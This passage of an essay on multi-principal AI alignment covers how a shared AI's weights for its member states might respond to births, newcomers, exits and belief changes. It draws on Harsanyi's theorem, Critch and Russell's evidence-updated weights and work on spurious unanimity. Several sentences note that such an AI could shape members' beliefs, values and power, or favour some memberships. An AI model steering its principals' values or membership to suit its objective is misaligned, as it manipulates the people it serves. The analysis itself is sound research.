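# Sharing an AI among a changing set of people: newcomers, future generations and the renegotiation of weights

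## What a shared AI's weights are and how its membership can change

A shared AI is a single AI system that acts on behalf of several members with different aims. The members may be people, companies or states. Before they build the system, they have to settle how much each member's interests will count in its decisions, and the usual proposal is to give each member a numerical weight. Most of the theory behind that proposal takes the list of members as given. In practice, children are born, outsiders ask to join, members leave or die, and those who stay grow stronger or weaker or change their minds. There is no settled view on whether the weights should change too, or who should get to change them.

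*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes the case that motivates much of this work, in which two nations, allies or adversaries, must decide whether to deploy one very powerful AI together. If they can't agree on what it should do, each may build its own, and the race would leave each with less time to make sure its system is safe. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) concludes that nobody will build the joint system unless each party separately finds sharing attractive. *New paper*, the announcement of that result by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch was a research fellow, argues that sharing ought to look attractive because two AIs aligned with different groups differ from each other far less than either differs from a misaligned one. Developers disagree about how hard alignment is, so this argument won't persuade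 all of them, but better terms for sharing might persuade the others.

Suppose the two states agree on equal weights and switch the system on, and ten years later a third state appears with enough computing power to build a rival. Critch and Russell don't say whether the third state gets a weight or, if so, whose share shrinks and who decides. Their theorem covers any number of principals (their word for members), but all of them are present when the agent starts. They leave to future work even the case in which these principals keep some active control over the agent afterwards.

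### Utilities and weights

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the member likes better. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows how to derive these numbers from gambles. Suppose someone likes bananas best, strawberries second and coconuts least. Bananas get a utility of 1 and coconuts 0. The person is then offered either a strawberry for certain or a gamble that gives a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise. The strawberry's utility is the value of *s* at which the person doesn't mind which they get, say 0.7. The utility of any gamble is then its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An even chance of a strawberry or a coconut therefore has a utility of 0.35. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

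For two members, the simplest objective that a shared AI could maximise is the weighted sum

$$U = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$$

where U₁ and U₂ are the members' utility functions and w₁ and w₂ their weights. Machine learning uses the word "weight" for something else, the numerical parameters inside a neural network. Here a weight is a member's share in the objective and nothing more.

A made-up case shows how much a newcomer can change. The shared AI must choose between two plans, and the three states value them like this:

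| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Plan Y | 4 | 7 | 6 |

When A and B are the only members and each has a weight of one half, X scores 6 and Y scores 5.5, so the AI picks X. If C joins and each member gets a weight of one third, X scores 4 and Y scores about 5.7, so the AI picks Y. The choice changes even though A and B want the same things as before and their weights are still equal to each other.

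Multiplying A's utilities by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves every decision the same. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing in a negotiation until the members have agreed on a common scale for their utilities. A newcomer's utilities must also be put on that scale before anyone can say what share it has received.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The standard argument for using a sum rather than some other formula comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who derived it in 1955 from two premises. The first is that each individual and the group as a whole must follow expected utility theory. The second is that the group must respect unanimity about gambles, so that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the group is too. A stronger version of the second premise adds that if one gamble is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, the group prefers it.

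Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive, with almost no algebra, how good it is overall for Ann to get an apple and Bob a strawberry. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so the group's scale is set at 1 when both have bananas and 0 when both have coconuts. Suppose they face one of two gambles on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so neither minds which gamble they face, and the group can't mind either. But the group values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. The value of Ann having an apple and Bob a strawberry must therefore equal the value of Ann's apple with Bob on coconuts, plus the value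 of Bob's strawberry with Ann on coconuts.

If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the group ranks the outcomes as Ann does, so its value for her apple is a fixed multiple of her own utility for it. The same holds for Bob when Ann's outcome is fixed. These two multiples are the weights. If Ann's utility for an apple is 0.5, Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.7, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the group's value for Ann getting an apple and Bob getting a strawberry is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58.

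Someone who cares about equality can reject the argument at the coin toss, because Ann and Bob do well or badly together in the first gamble, while one of them always loses out in the second. Several of the philosophers whom Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite accept the unanimity principle for certain outcomes but reject it for gambles. The mathematics is more secure. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but later authors have supplied sound ones. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of unanimity still yield something close to a weighted sum.

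Two further assumptions are more serious problems for the case of the two states. One is that the members share the same beliefs. If Bob thinks the coin lands heads nine times in ten, he prefers the gamble that pays him on heads, and the derivation fails. Zuber (2015) also found that, for a much wider class of preferences, aggregation is impossible unless everybody, including the decision-maker, maximises expected utility with the same beliefs. Critch and Russell recover Harsanyi's fixed weights as the special case of shared beliefs. Where beliefs differ, the weights in their theorem change with the evidence.

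The set of members must also stay fixed. This assumption is easy to miss because Ann and Bob exist in every outcome of every gamble. If Carol exists only when a coin lands heads, it's no longer clear what "as good for everyone" would mean. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003), in *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem*, extend the result to populations of varying size, and *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) does so from different premises. But these theorems are about ranking populations from a moral point of view, and they don't establish what two states owe a third that has signed no agreement.

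Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights either. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 satisfy it, and so do weights of 0.99 and 0.01. With only the indifference version of the unanimity premise, a weight can even be negative. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk have to add a separate principle of impartiality to get equal weights, and that principle presupposes that one person's well-being is comparable with another's. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the similar point that a later version of the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of the utilities has a meaning of its own. The weights of a shared AI therefore have to come from ethics or from bargaining.

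### Efficiency, timing and the option to leave

Four terms recur in disputes over weights. An example from Critch and Russell illustrates three of them. Alice and Bob jointly own a robot that divides a cake, and each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one member better off without making another worse off. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on all the facts. Tossing a coin for the whole cake is worth 15 to each of them and splitting it is worth 20 to each, so the coin toss isn't Pareto-optimal. The split is Pareto-optimal, but so is giving Alice the whole cake, since any change that helps Bob would leave her with less. Critch makes the same point about his own result. He notes that a policy that maximises one player's utility and disregards the other's is Pareto-optimal, but that no two nations would agree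 to it.

Ex ante means judged by each member's own beliefs before the AI has observed or done anything. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. A policy that gives Alice the whole cake if it's red and Bob the whole cake if it's green is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 to each of them ex ante, so both prefer it to the split, which is worth 20 to each. If the robot then sees a green cake, Alice gets nothing.

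An aggregate is time-consistent if it later still prefers the plan it chooses today. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example that adds up two objectives, which could equally belong to two members. Play is worth 0.5 each time, and its value halves with every period of delay. Work is worth 0.3 each time, and its value falls by only a tenth per period. Playing forever scores 1.00 in total, and working forever scores 3.00. Playing once and then working forever scores 3.20, while playing twice first scores 3.18. The best plan is therefore to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice and plays again, so it never starts work and scores only 1.00.

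A member's fallback is what it can expect if it leaves the agreement or the agreement fails. Critch uses the negotiators' term BATNA, "best alternative to negotiated agreement". Suppose Alice could get 22 with a robot of her own. She would reject an even split that gave her 20, even if it were efficient, but she would accept the bet on the cake's colour, which she values at 27. If the cake then turns out green, she gets 0 from the agreement, and if her own robot is still available, she would do better to leave and take the 22. Critch and Russell acknowledge briefly that such contracts help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

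### How the membership changes

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, warn against assuming that a system's stakeholders will stay the same from deployment to the end of its life. They group new stakeholders together with old stakeholders whose values have changed. When setting weights, it helps to distinguish more finely between these changes, because they leave people in very different bargaining positions.

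Births bring in people who didn't exist at the founding, so they couldn't bargain then and had no fallback to bargain with. Whether a birth changes the membership depends on who the members are. If they are states, a new citizen may change what one state wants without changing which states are members.

Admissions bring in parties who already existed outside the agreement, such as the third state with its data centres, and who have their own plans and fallback. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) offers one mathematical way to handle their arrival. It uses an "extended Pareto" condition, which says roughly that where two separate coalitions agree, the coalition that merges them must agree too. If preferences vary enough, each individual then has the same weight in every coalition they join. Founders with weights of 2 and 1 hold two thirds and one third of the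 objective. Once a newcomer with weight 1 joins, they hold a half and a quarter, so both shares shrink but their ratio stays the same. Again, the mathematics doesn't determine why the newcomer's weight should be 1 rather than 5.

Exits and deaths both shorten the list of members. A state that leaves takes its resources with it and may race against the remaining members. A dead member can't compete, although the survivors may feel bound by what it wanted.

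In the remaining kind of change, the members stay the same but their beliefs or power shift. A state that doubles its computing capacity has a better fallback than it had when it negotiated the agreement. Members' values can also drift, which affects the agreement in much the same way.

The AI's own actions can most directly cause this last kind of change. What the system reports to its members shapes their beliefs, and what it allots to them shapes their power. For example, a robot that gives Bob the cake also leaves him stronger in the next negotiation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) offers a formal model of how an assistant could change values. It simulates users who each have a personal assistant, and in every step the assistant pulls the user's values some fraction of the way towards its stored model of them. If the user is at 0.8 on some scale, the stored model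 is at 0.5 and the fraction is a tenth, the user moves to 0.77. The stored model can be out of date, so the assistant may pull the user towards values they used to hold. The simulation assumes this pull rather than measuring it in real users. It also gives each person their own assistant, so it supports claims about shared systems only indirectly.

The link is an inference for births, admissions, exits and deaths, though an easy one. An AI that runs hospitals or sets childcare policy affects how long people live and how many children they have. An AI that advises on treaties affects who joins, and one that serves a member badly enough may drive that member out. A rule that ties the weights to the current membership can therefore give the AI a reason to favour some memberships over others.

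### Four views of what should happen to the weights

- Settle everything at founding: the founders agree once on the weights and on how they respond to evidence, as in Critch and Russell's theorem, and nobody reopens the agreement.
- Count future people from the start: the original objective already includes people who don't exist yet, much as in the approach that Pitis describes, which treats each period as a generation with preferences of its own and aggregates over all of them.
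- Recompute from those present: the operators gather preferences afresh from whoever is around, which is roughly how *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) updates the "jury" of modelled users that votes on an AI's decisions.
- Renegotiate as fallbacks change: the members revise the weights whenever one of them could do better by leaving, a possibility for which Critch's theorem makes no allowance.

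## One agreement at founding, with weights that move only with the evidence

Suppose the two states bargain once, before they switch the AI on, over how much weight each will get. They build the agreed weights into the system, along with a rule that changes them as evidence comes in, and nobody adjusts them by hand afterwards. Critch derived such a rule in 2017, as a step towards what he called negotiable reinforcement learning, and he and Russell restated it in their joint paper. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent that follows the rule.

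Founders shouldn't adopt a policy if another looks better to all of them. That requirement is hard to reject, and with a few assumptions it implies the rule. Founders who disagree about the facts but insist on fixed weights may therefore pass up a deal that all of them wanted. The rule also shortens the negotiation, which matters because Critch expects parties who find bargaining difficult or complicated to give up and build separate, competing machines. Once the founders have declared their beliefs and put their utilities on a common scale, the rule leaves only the starting weights to negotiate.

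### From efficiency to a hidden coin

Each member brings to the negotiation a utility function over whole histories of the world and a set of beliefs about how the world works, including how it responds to the AI's actions and what the AI's sensors will pick up. Members can differ in both, but they must agree on which actions the AI can take, which observations it can receive and how many steps it will run for. A policy is a rule that selects an action, or a lottery over actions, for every possible record of what the AI has done and observed so far.

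Now draw a graph with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, and plot each policy as a point, using Alice's beliefs for her score and Bob's beliefs for his. The AI can also toss a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow, so every point on the line between two policies is available too. The available points therefore fill a region with straight sides and no dents. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right edge. Because the region has no dents, a straight line can touch it at any point on that edge and leave the whole region on one side, and the slope of the line gives a pair of weights. A policy is therefore Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some weights that are at least zero and add up to one, it maximises

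$$w_1\,E_1[U_1] + w_2\,E_2[U_2]$$

where E₁ is an expectation under member 1's beliefs and E₂ an expectation under member 2's. The formula looks like Harsanyi's, except that the members no longer share an expectation. The AI judges what a policy is worth to Alice by Alice's beliefs, even if Bob thinks those beliefs are absurd.

Suppose a coin lands on 1 with probability w₁ and on 2 with probability w₂, and the AI can't see the result. If it lands on 1, the world works as member 1 believes and only member 1's utility counts. If it lands on 2, the same goes for member 2. A single owner facing this hidden coin would value a policy at w₁ times its value in the first case plus w₂ times its value in the second, which is the sum above. Serving two members who disagree is therefore the same problem as serving one owner who is unsure of one fact. Critch calls the coin a fiction because it links how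 the world is to whose wishes ought to count, and no physical fact does that. But it lets engineers use existing planning methods for systems with one owner.

A single owner would revise the odds on the coin by Bayes' rule. The probability of each side is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by the probability which that side gave to the evidence. In terms of members,

$$\text{current weight of } j \;\propto\; w_j \times P_j(\text{observations so far} \mid \text{actions so far})$$

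where P_j is the probability that member j gave to those observations in advance. The AI's own actions don't count as evidence for anybody, only what it observes after taking them. At each step the AI chooses the action with the highest weighted sum under the current weights, and it works out each member's expected utility from that member's beliefs, updated on the same evidence. If all members started with the same beliefs, they gave the evidence the same probability, so the weights never move.

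This derivation requires that the members know each other's beliefs before they sign and still disagree. If Bob's opinion came as news to Alice, she might change her mind on hearing it, and the bargain would then rest on beliefs she no longer held. Critch and Russell assume that the members have already discussed their beliefs. Where they haven't, Critch suggests that they might trade, with Alice giving up some of her weight in return for something Bob knows.

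### The cake, one observation at a time

In advance, Alice and Bob each value the bet on the cake's colour at 27 and an even split at 20, but no fixed weights can produce the bet. Let Alice's weight be *r* and Bob's be 1 − *r*. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it to Alice if *r* is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if *r* is below one third, and splits it if *r* is in between. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie, and the robot could let the colour decide between them. Critch and Russell check these cases and find that one of the two people would still expect no more than 20.

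With weights that follow the evidence, the robot starts by giving Alice and Bob a weight of 0.5 each, then looks at the cake. Suppose it's red. Alice gave that a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1. The robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave, which yields 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. It then rescales these to add up to one, so Alice's weight is now 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1.

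| What the robot has seen | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Score if Alice gets it all | Score if they split | Score if Bob gets it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| A red cake | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| A green cake | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

The colour matters to them only because they disagree about it. Critch and Russell compare this to a bet of $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer affects nothing else the two people do, but whoever holds the stakes has to look it up.

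The rule doesn't make people bet over every small difference in belief. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, a red cake would move the weights to 60/40, and the robot would still split the cake. Both would prefer this, since the bet would be worth only 18 to each. The starting weights also still matter. If Alice starts with a weight of 0.9 and both hold their original beliefs, a red cake goes to her, but a green one only moves the weights to 50/50, so the robot splits it. This is worth 29 to Alice and 18 to Bob.

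Before the robot looks, Alice expects her future weight to be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Bob expects the same for himself, by the same calculation. Each founder expects to control most of the AI, which is a large part of why the contract is easy to sign.

Over a long agreement, the weights can move much further than they do with one cake. If one member gives every observation a probability 1% higher than the other member does, the ratio between their weights grows by a factor of about 21,000 after a thousand observations. A system that helps run two countries would make that many observations very quickly. The ratio stops moving if the member who is behind also learns from the evidence and comes to make the same predictions as the other, but by then the other may have almost all the weight, even if they started as equals.

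### An experiment on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tried the rule in FrozenLake, a standard toy problem in which a simulated agent crosses a grid one square at a time to reach a goal. Their version has two goals and two members. Member 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and is certain that every move works as intended. Member 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of landing the agent on a neighbouring square it didn't aim for. The researchers computed one policy with an existing planning method for single-owner problems, then ran it on a lake where moves never fail and on a slippery one.

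On the lake where moves never fail, the agent first headed for goal 2, in the top right corner. Member 1 had given each move a probability of 1 of succeeding and member 2 had given it 0.8, so each success shifted the weights slightly towards member 1. By frame 9 the agent had made eight successful moves in a row. Member 2 had given that run a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the ratio of member 1's weight to member 2's had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned downwards towards goal 1. On the slippery lake the first move failed, which member 1 had thought impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once and the agent went to goal 2.

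A weight of zero is permanent, because zero times anything is zero. A founder who is certain of something and turns out to be wrong even once has no say for the rest of the agreement, however good its later predictions are. States that hope to share an AI for decades would therefore be unwise to declare certainty about anything. They could also agree on a minimum weight for each member, but they would then give up some of the bets that, by the theorem, they both want.

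Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing member would expect at each point along the two routes, because they thought a member who expected little from the agent's future actions might be tempted to end cooperation. From each point, they simulated 100 continuations in the world the losing member believed in and took the average reward as that member's estimate of its prospects. On the lake where moves never fail, member 2's estimate stayed high until frame 9 and fell sharply once the agent turned. Member 2 probably stayed hopeful because it expected a slip at any moment, and a single slip would have given it all the weight. On the slippery lake, member 1 knew after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1.

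These runs confirm that the agent settles the bet as the theorem requires, and they suggest that a loser may notice its position late and suddenly. They are weak evidence about whether real members would leave, because the simulated members cannot leave the agreement and keep believing in their own version of the lake whatever happens. There were also only two runs, on one small grid.

### Who would want to change the agreement afterwards

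The founders will never unanimously vote to replace the AI's plan. Suppose the AI has been running for ten years and somebody proposes a different plan for the remaining years. If both founders preferred the new plan, each judging by their own beliefs as updated on what the AI has observed, it would have a higher weighted sum under the current weights. But the AI is already following the plan with the highest such sum, so the rest of the original plan is still Pareto-optimal.

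The hidden coin also shows this. When a single owner has chosen the best plan for a whole period, the rest of that plan is still the best choice at any later point, whatever has happened so far. Critch and Russell take this from Richard Bellman's work on planning in the 1950s. The agent in the earlier example that forever put off starting work lacked this property. An aggregate can also lack it if it keeps averaging the members' updated beliefs with fixed weights.

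The guarantee depends on the members learning what the AI learns and nothing else. If both founders discover something that the AI can't observe, or if their values change, they may agree to amend the contract. Allowing unanimous amendments would not make the contract worse.

Unanimity doesn't help the loser, though. After the robot has seen a red cake, Bob is due to get nothing. He would rather split the cake, which would give him 20, but Alice has no reason to agree because she would drop from 30 to 20. Bob therefore wants to get out of the plan even though it is efficient, which is why Critch and Russell say the benefits of such contracts depend on the principals' willingness to uphold them.

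The bet is worth 27 to Alice and Bob only if they expect the loser to accept the loss. Suppose Bob is strong enough to force a split whenever he loses, while Alice has to accept her losses. Alice now expects half a cake with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1, which is worth 18 to her. A plain split is worth 20, so she won't sign. If both can force a split after losing, they always split, and neither gets the extra 7 they each hoped to gain from the bet.

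Alice and Bob could take a broken contract to court, but no court has the power to enforce an agreement between two states that share a very powerful AI. Enforcement would depend on the AI itself or on each state's fear of what the other would do. The pressure to break the agreement also grows as the weights move, because the state whose weight is falling has less to lose by leaving. The theorem doesn't account for what that state could gain by threatening to leave, which is a question for bargaining theory.

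### A newcomer with no weight

The third state arrives in year ten. Whether a plan that ignores a whole country is inefficient depends on which version of the Pareto principle applies. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin describes two versions in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015). The weak version covers only cases where everyone strictly prefers one option to another. The strong version also covers cases where one option is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody else.

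The founders' plan was efficient for A and B, so every alternative leaves at least one of them no better off, and none can be strictly better for all of A, B and C. Giving the newcomer C a weight of zero therefore doesn't violate the weak Pareto condition. Adding members makes the condition easier to satisfy, because it rules out a plan only when an alternative is better for every member. Desai and colleagues use this weak version, and their theorem allows weights of zero.

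The strong version of efficiency would help C only when A and B are both exactly indifferent between two plans. The AI would then have to choose the one C prefers. Critch and Russell define efficiency in the strong sense but also allow weights of zero. This is not quite consistent, because an AI that gives a member zero weight can choose the plan that member likes less even when the others are indifferent.

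Requiring efficiency does not settle how much weight C should get, as plans X and Y from the earlier example show. A, B and C value plan X at 10, 2 and 0, and plan Y at 4, 7 and 6. Suppose C has some weight and A and B share the rest equally. The AI chooses X if C's weight is below one thirteenth and Y if it is above. Both plans are efficient, because X is the best plan for A and Y is the best plan for B. An efficiency requirement therefore allows C to have no weight, an equal share or complete control.

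The rule for updating weights can't determine C's weight. It multiplies a member's starting weight by the probability that the member gave in advance to what the AI has observed, and C gave no probabilities in advance. If C may state its beliefs now, it can claim to have expected the last ten years exactly as they happened. A and B made real forecasts and gave that exact history a tiny probability, so C would get nearly all the weight even if it started with very little. Somebody has to choose C's weight directly, which the founding agreement was supposed to make unnecessary.

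The founders could plan for this by instructing the AI to serve newcomers under certain conditions, since a policy can depend on anything the AI observes, including the arrival of a third state. But under the theorem, they have no reason to do so beyond their own utility functions. A founder who loves its grandchildren will provide for them, while one who regards C as a rival will provide for C only if it gains by doing so.

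### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to the split, Alice because she expects a red cake and Bob because he expects a green one. At least one of them has a badly mistaken forecast. Mongin (1997) calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside observer no reason to go along with what everybody wants.

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a rich neighbour that has modernised fast. One group in the poor country dislikes the old way of life and wants the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many goods and people that this way of life will disappear. The other group loves the old way of life and wants the bridge because they expect it to change almost nothing. An international organisation has offered to build it as soon as the country agrees. Mongin thinks the organisation shouldn't treat the two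 groups' agreement as a reason to build. He argues that an observer needs reasons, and that the bare fact that people prefer something isn't one. The observer can adopt people's reasons for their preferences, but here those reasons point in opposite directions. Mongin concludes that the observer has to decide on some other basis, not that the bridge is a bad idea.

Such cases are common. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of decision under uncertainty, two people will agree on some choice for opposite reasons whenever they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways and their probabilities differ at all. Nearly any two founders of a shared AI will meet these conditions. He also constructs a case with no uncertainty, in which everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group welcomes the first effect and dislikes the second,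 and the other group feels the reverse, but each thinks the effect it likes is larger, so both support the bridge. If he's right about this case, the problem extends beyond bets and also affects Harsanyi's theorem, where the members share all their beliefs.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a harsher example. Two gentlemen may fight a duel, and either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each values the duel at 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, so both want to fight. If they had similar beliefs, at least one would back down. Similarly, two states racing to build a powerful AI can both refuse to share because each is confident of winning. The objection therefore applies to some decisions to race as well as to some contracts for sharing.

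Gilboa and colleagues respond by narrowing the Pareto condition, so that society has to respect unanimous indifference only between options whose outcomes have probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove from this that society's utility function must be a weighted combination of the individuals' utility functions, and its beliefs a weighted combination of their beliefs. A robot that gave Alice's and Bob's utilities and beliefs equal weight would think red and green equally likely. It would then value the bet on the colour at only 15 for each of them, so it would split the cake.

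This approach and the founding contract are two responses to the same problem. Mongin had proved earlier that, under mild technical conditions, an aggregate that behaves like a single rational person, with one set of beliefs and one utility function, can respect every unanimous preference only by adopting the beliefs or the tastes of one individual, and sometimes not at all. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep the single rational person and drop some of the unanimous preferences. Critch and Russell respect all of them, but their AI evaluates each member's interests with different beliefs, and it can be described as a single rational person only by adding an imaginary coin. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) also traces similar impossibility results, for people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, to spurious unanimity.

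Rejecting every agreement between people whose beliefs differ would go too far. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, describe a computer scientist who is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed but isn't willing to risk her own money. An investor thinks the chance is only 30%, but he is willing to put up the money in return for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if they shared her belief, or if they shared his, because it spreads a risk and doesn't depend on their disagreement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler therefore ask whether everyone would still gain under any single shared belief. The cake bet fails this test because Alice prefers the bet to the split only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third.

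This test has a practical advantage for a shared AI, because it requires knowing the members' utilities but not their beliefs. Critch worries that members would misreport their beliefs to get better terms, but doing so wouldn't help them under this test. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* instead counts unanimity only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable. If the members were two rival states, someone would have to decide whose beliefs are reasonable, and it seems unlikely that either state would leave that decision to the other.

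Even people who agree about the probabilities can both be wrong in a way an observer can spot. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. They then tell an observer whether they think the number of white balls drawn is even or odd. Someone who drew black expects the other person did too, and says even, since zero is even. Someone who drew white expects the other person drew black, and says odd. If both say odd, the observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is two and both are wrong.

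A shared AI that collects its members' beliefs could be in the same position as the observer. In the urn case, the two people can fix the problem by hearing each other's answers, after which both change their minds. Critch and Russell assume that the members already know each other's beliefs, which is meant to rule out such mistakes. The assumption doesn't answer the objection about the bridge, because the founders' bets depend on the disagreements that remain after discussion.

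### Counting only the preferences that survive the evidence

In *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, Marcus Pivato (2022) considers people who disagree about the laws behind some process and update their beliefs as it unfolds. His "eventual Pareto" principle applies the Pareto principle only to preferences that remain stable in the long run as the evidence comes in.

In the cake example, Bob prefers the bet to the split before the robot looks, but prefers the split once he knows that the cake is red. Because the evidence changed his preference, the principle gives the robot no reason to honour the earlier one. Alice and Bob also both prefer splitting the cake to tossing a coin for all of it. Learning the colour couldn't change that preference, so the robot has to respect it.

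Pivato proves that even this reduced principle requires the planner to be a utilitarian. The principle barely constrains the planner's beliefs, apart from a weak requirement that they be compatible with the individuals' beliefs. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) takes a similar approach, which it describes as concentrating on the ethical problem and leaving the problem of beliefs for other methods to solve later.

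If the two states adopted this approach, evidence would change the AI's predictions, but a state that made poor forecasts would keep its weight. That removes a major reason for losers to leave, and a newcomer wouldn't find one founder holding nearly all the weight because of bets settled before it arrived. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the AI's starting beliefs. If one state thinks a new technology is safe and the other thinks it's catastrophic, they will fight over that choice as hard as they would have fought over the weights. The AI also has to act well before the long run, when it may still be unclear which preferences will last.

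### Why the founders' consent still matters

All these objections take the position of an observer asking what other people's preferences justify. Two states negotiating a treaty are in a different position, because there is no shared AI unless both sign. If one refuses, pointing out that its beliefs are poorly founded doesn't help.

The critics leave room for this reply. Mongin separates the Pareto principle from what he calls democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. Voters might unanimously elect a candidate even though some of them prefer another and are voting tactically. The Pareto principle doesn't apply, since their preferences weren't unanimous, but their choice is still legitimate because they made it. Mongin accepts that spurious agreement causes some trouble for democratic sovereignty but doesn't think it calls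 the idea into question. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue only that society can't justify the duel in their example by pointing out that both men want it, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

Critch's practical version of the reply is that nobody will build the shared AI unless each party finds sharing attractive. On this view, the founders' bets may be worth allowing even if they rest on mistakes, as long as they lead to an agreement that prevents a race.

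The strength of this argument depends on the founders' fallbacks. The bet on the cake is worth 27 to each member and the split is worth 20. If each could get only 15 alone, both would accept the split, and a ban on betting wouldn't endanger the agreement. If each could get 30 alone, neither would accept even the bet. The agreement depends on the bet only if at least one fallback lies between 20 and 27 and neither is above 27. Nobody knows how often real negotiations over AI would fall into that range. A fallback may itself result from overconfidence, as with the duellists, since what a state expects to get alone depends on how it rates its chances in a race. Sharing information might then be better than writing a bet into the AI. The founding contract already assumes that the members have shared their information, and it is most useful for the disagreements that remain.

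Consent also covers only those who gave it. Alice and Bob are betting with their own cake, but two governments that let the weights of a powerful AI depend on their forecasts are betting with the prospects of their citizens, including those not yet born, and of the third state, which didn't sign the agreement.

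## Giving future people weight from the start

The two founding states could write a contract that gives the AI an objective with a term for everyone it will ever affect, including people who won't be born for decades. When a child is born in year ten, nobody would have to amend the objective or make room for a new weight, because the AI would have taken that child's interests into account from the start.

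This approach fits births better than admissions, because the third state may refuse terms that others wrote on its behalf and an unborn child can't. The child therefore depends entirely on how the founders write its term.

Economists have worked on the same problem since at least the 1920s, with a government or an imaginary "planner" in place of the AI. They disagree about whether the unborn should get any weight. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, list Ramsey, Pigou and Sen among those in favour. They list Eckstein, Bain and Marglin among those opposed, who thought that a government's decisions should reflect only the preferences of people now alive.

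### How patient the planner has to be

A discount factor measures patience. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 values a benefit in the next period at 0.9 times the same benefit now, and a benefit two periods away at 0.81 times. In Feng and Ke's model, each person lives for one period and cares about what happens in that period and later ones, but not earlier ones. Each person has one child, who inherits the parent's tastes and discount factor.

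The planner must meet three conditions. It must maximise expected utility with a single constant discount factor, which ensures that it keeps to its plans. It must also be "intergenerationally Pareto", meaning that if everyone in the present generation and all later ones prefers one policy to another, the planner does too. Finally, it must give everyone in every generation a weight above zero.

Earlier work used a Pareto condition that counted only the preferences of the living, which forces a planner with a constant discount factor to copy one person's preferences. Counting later generations as well gives the planner more freedom, since more people have to agree before it must follow them. Feng and Ke imagine a generation so selfish that everybody in it would sacrifice the environment to consume more. A planner that consults only the living has to let them, but one that also consults their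 descendants may refuse.

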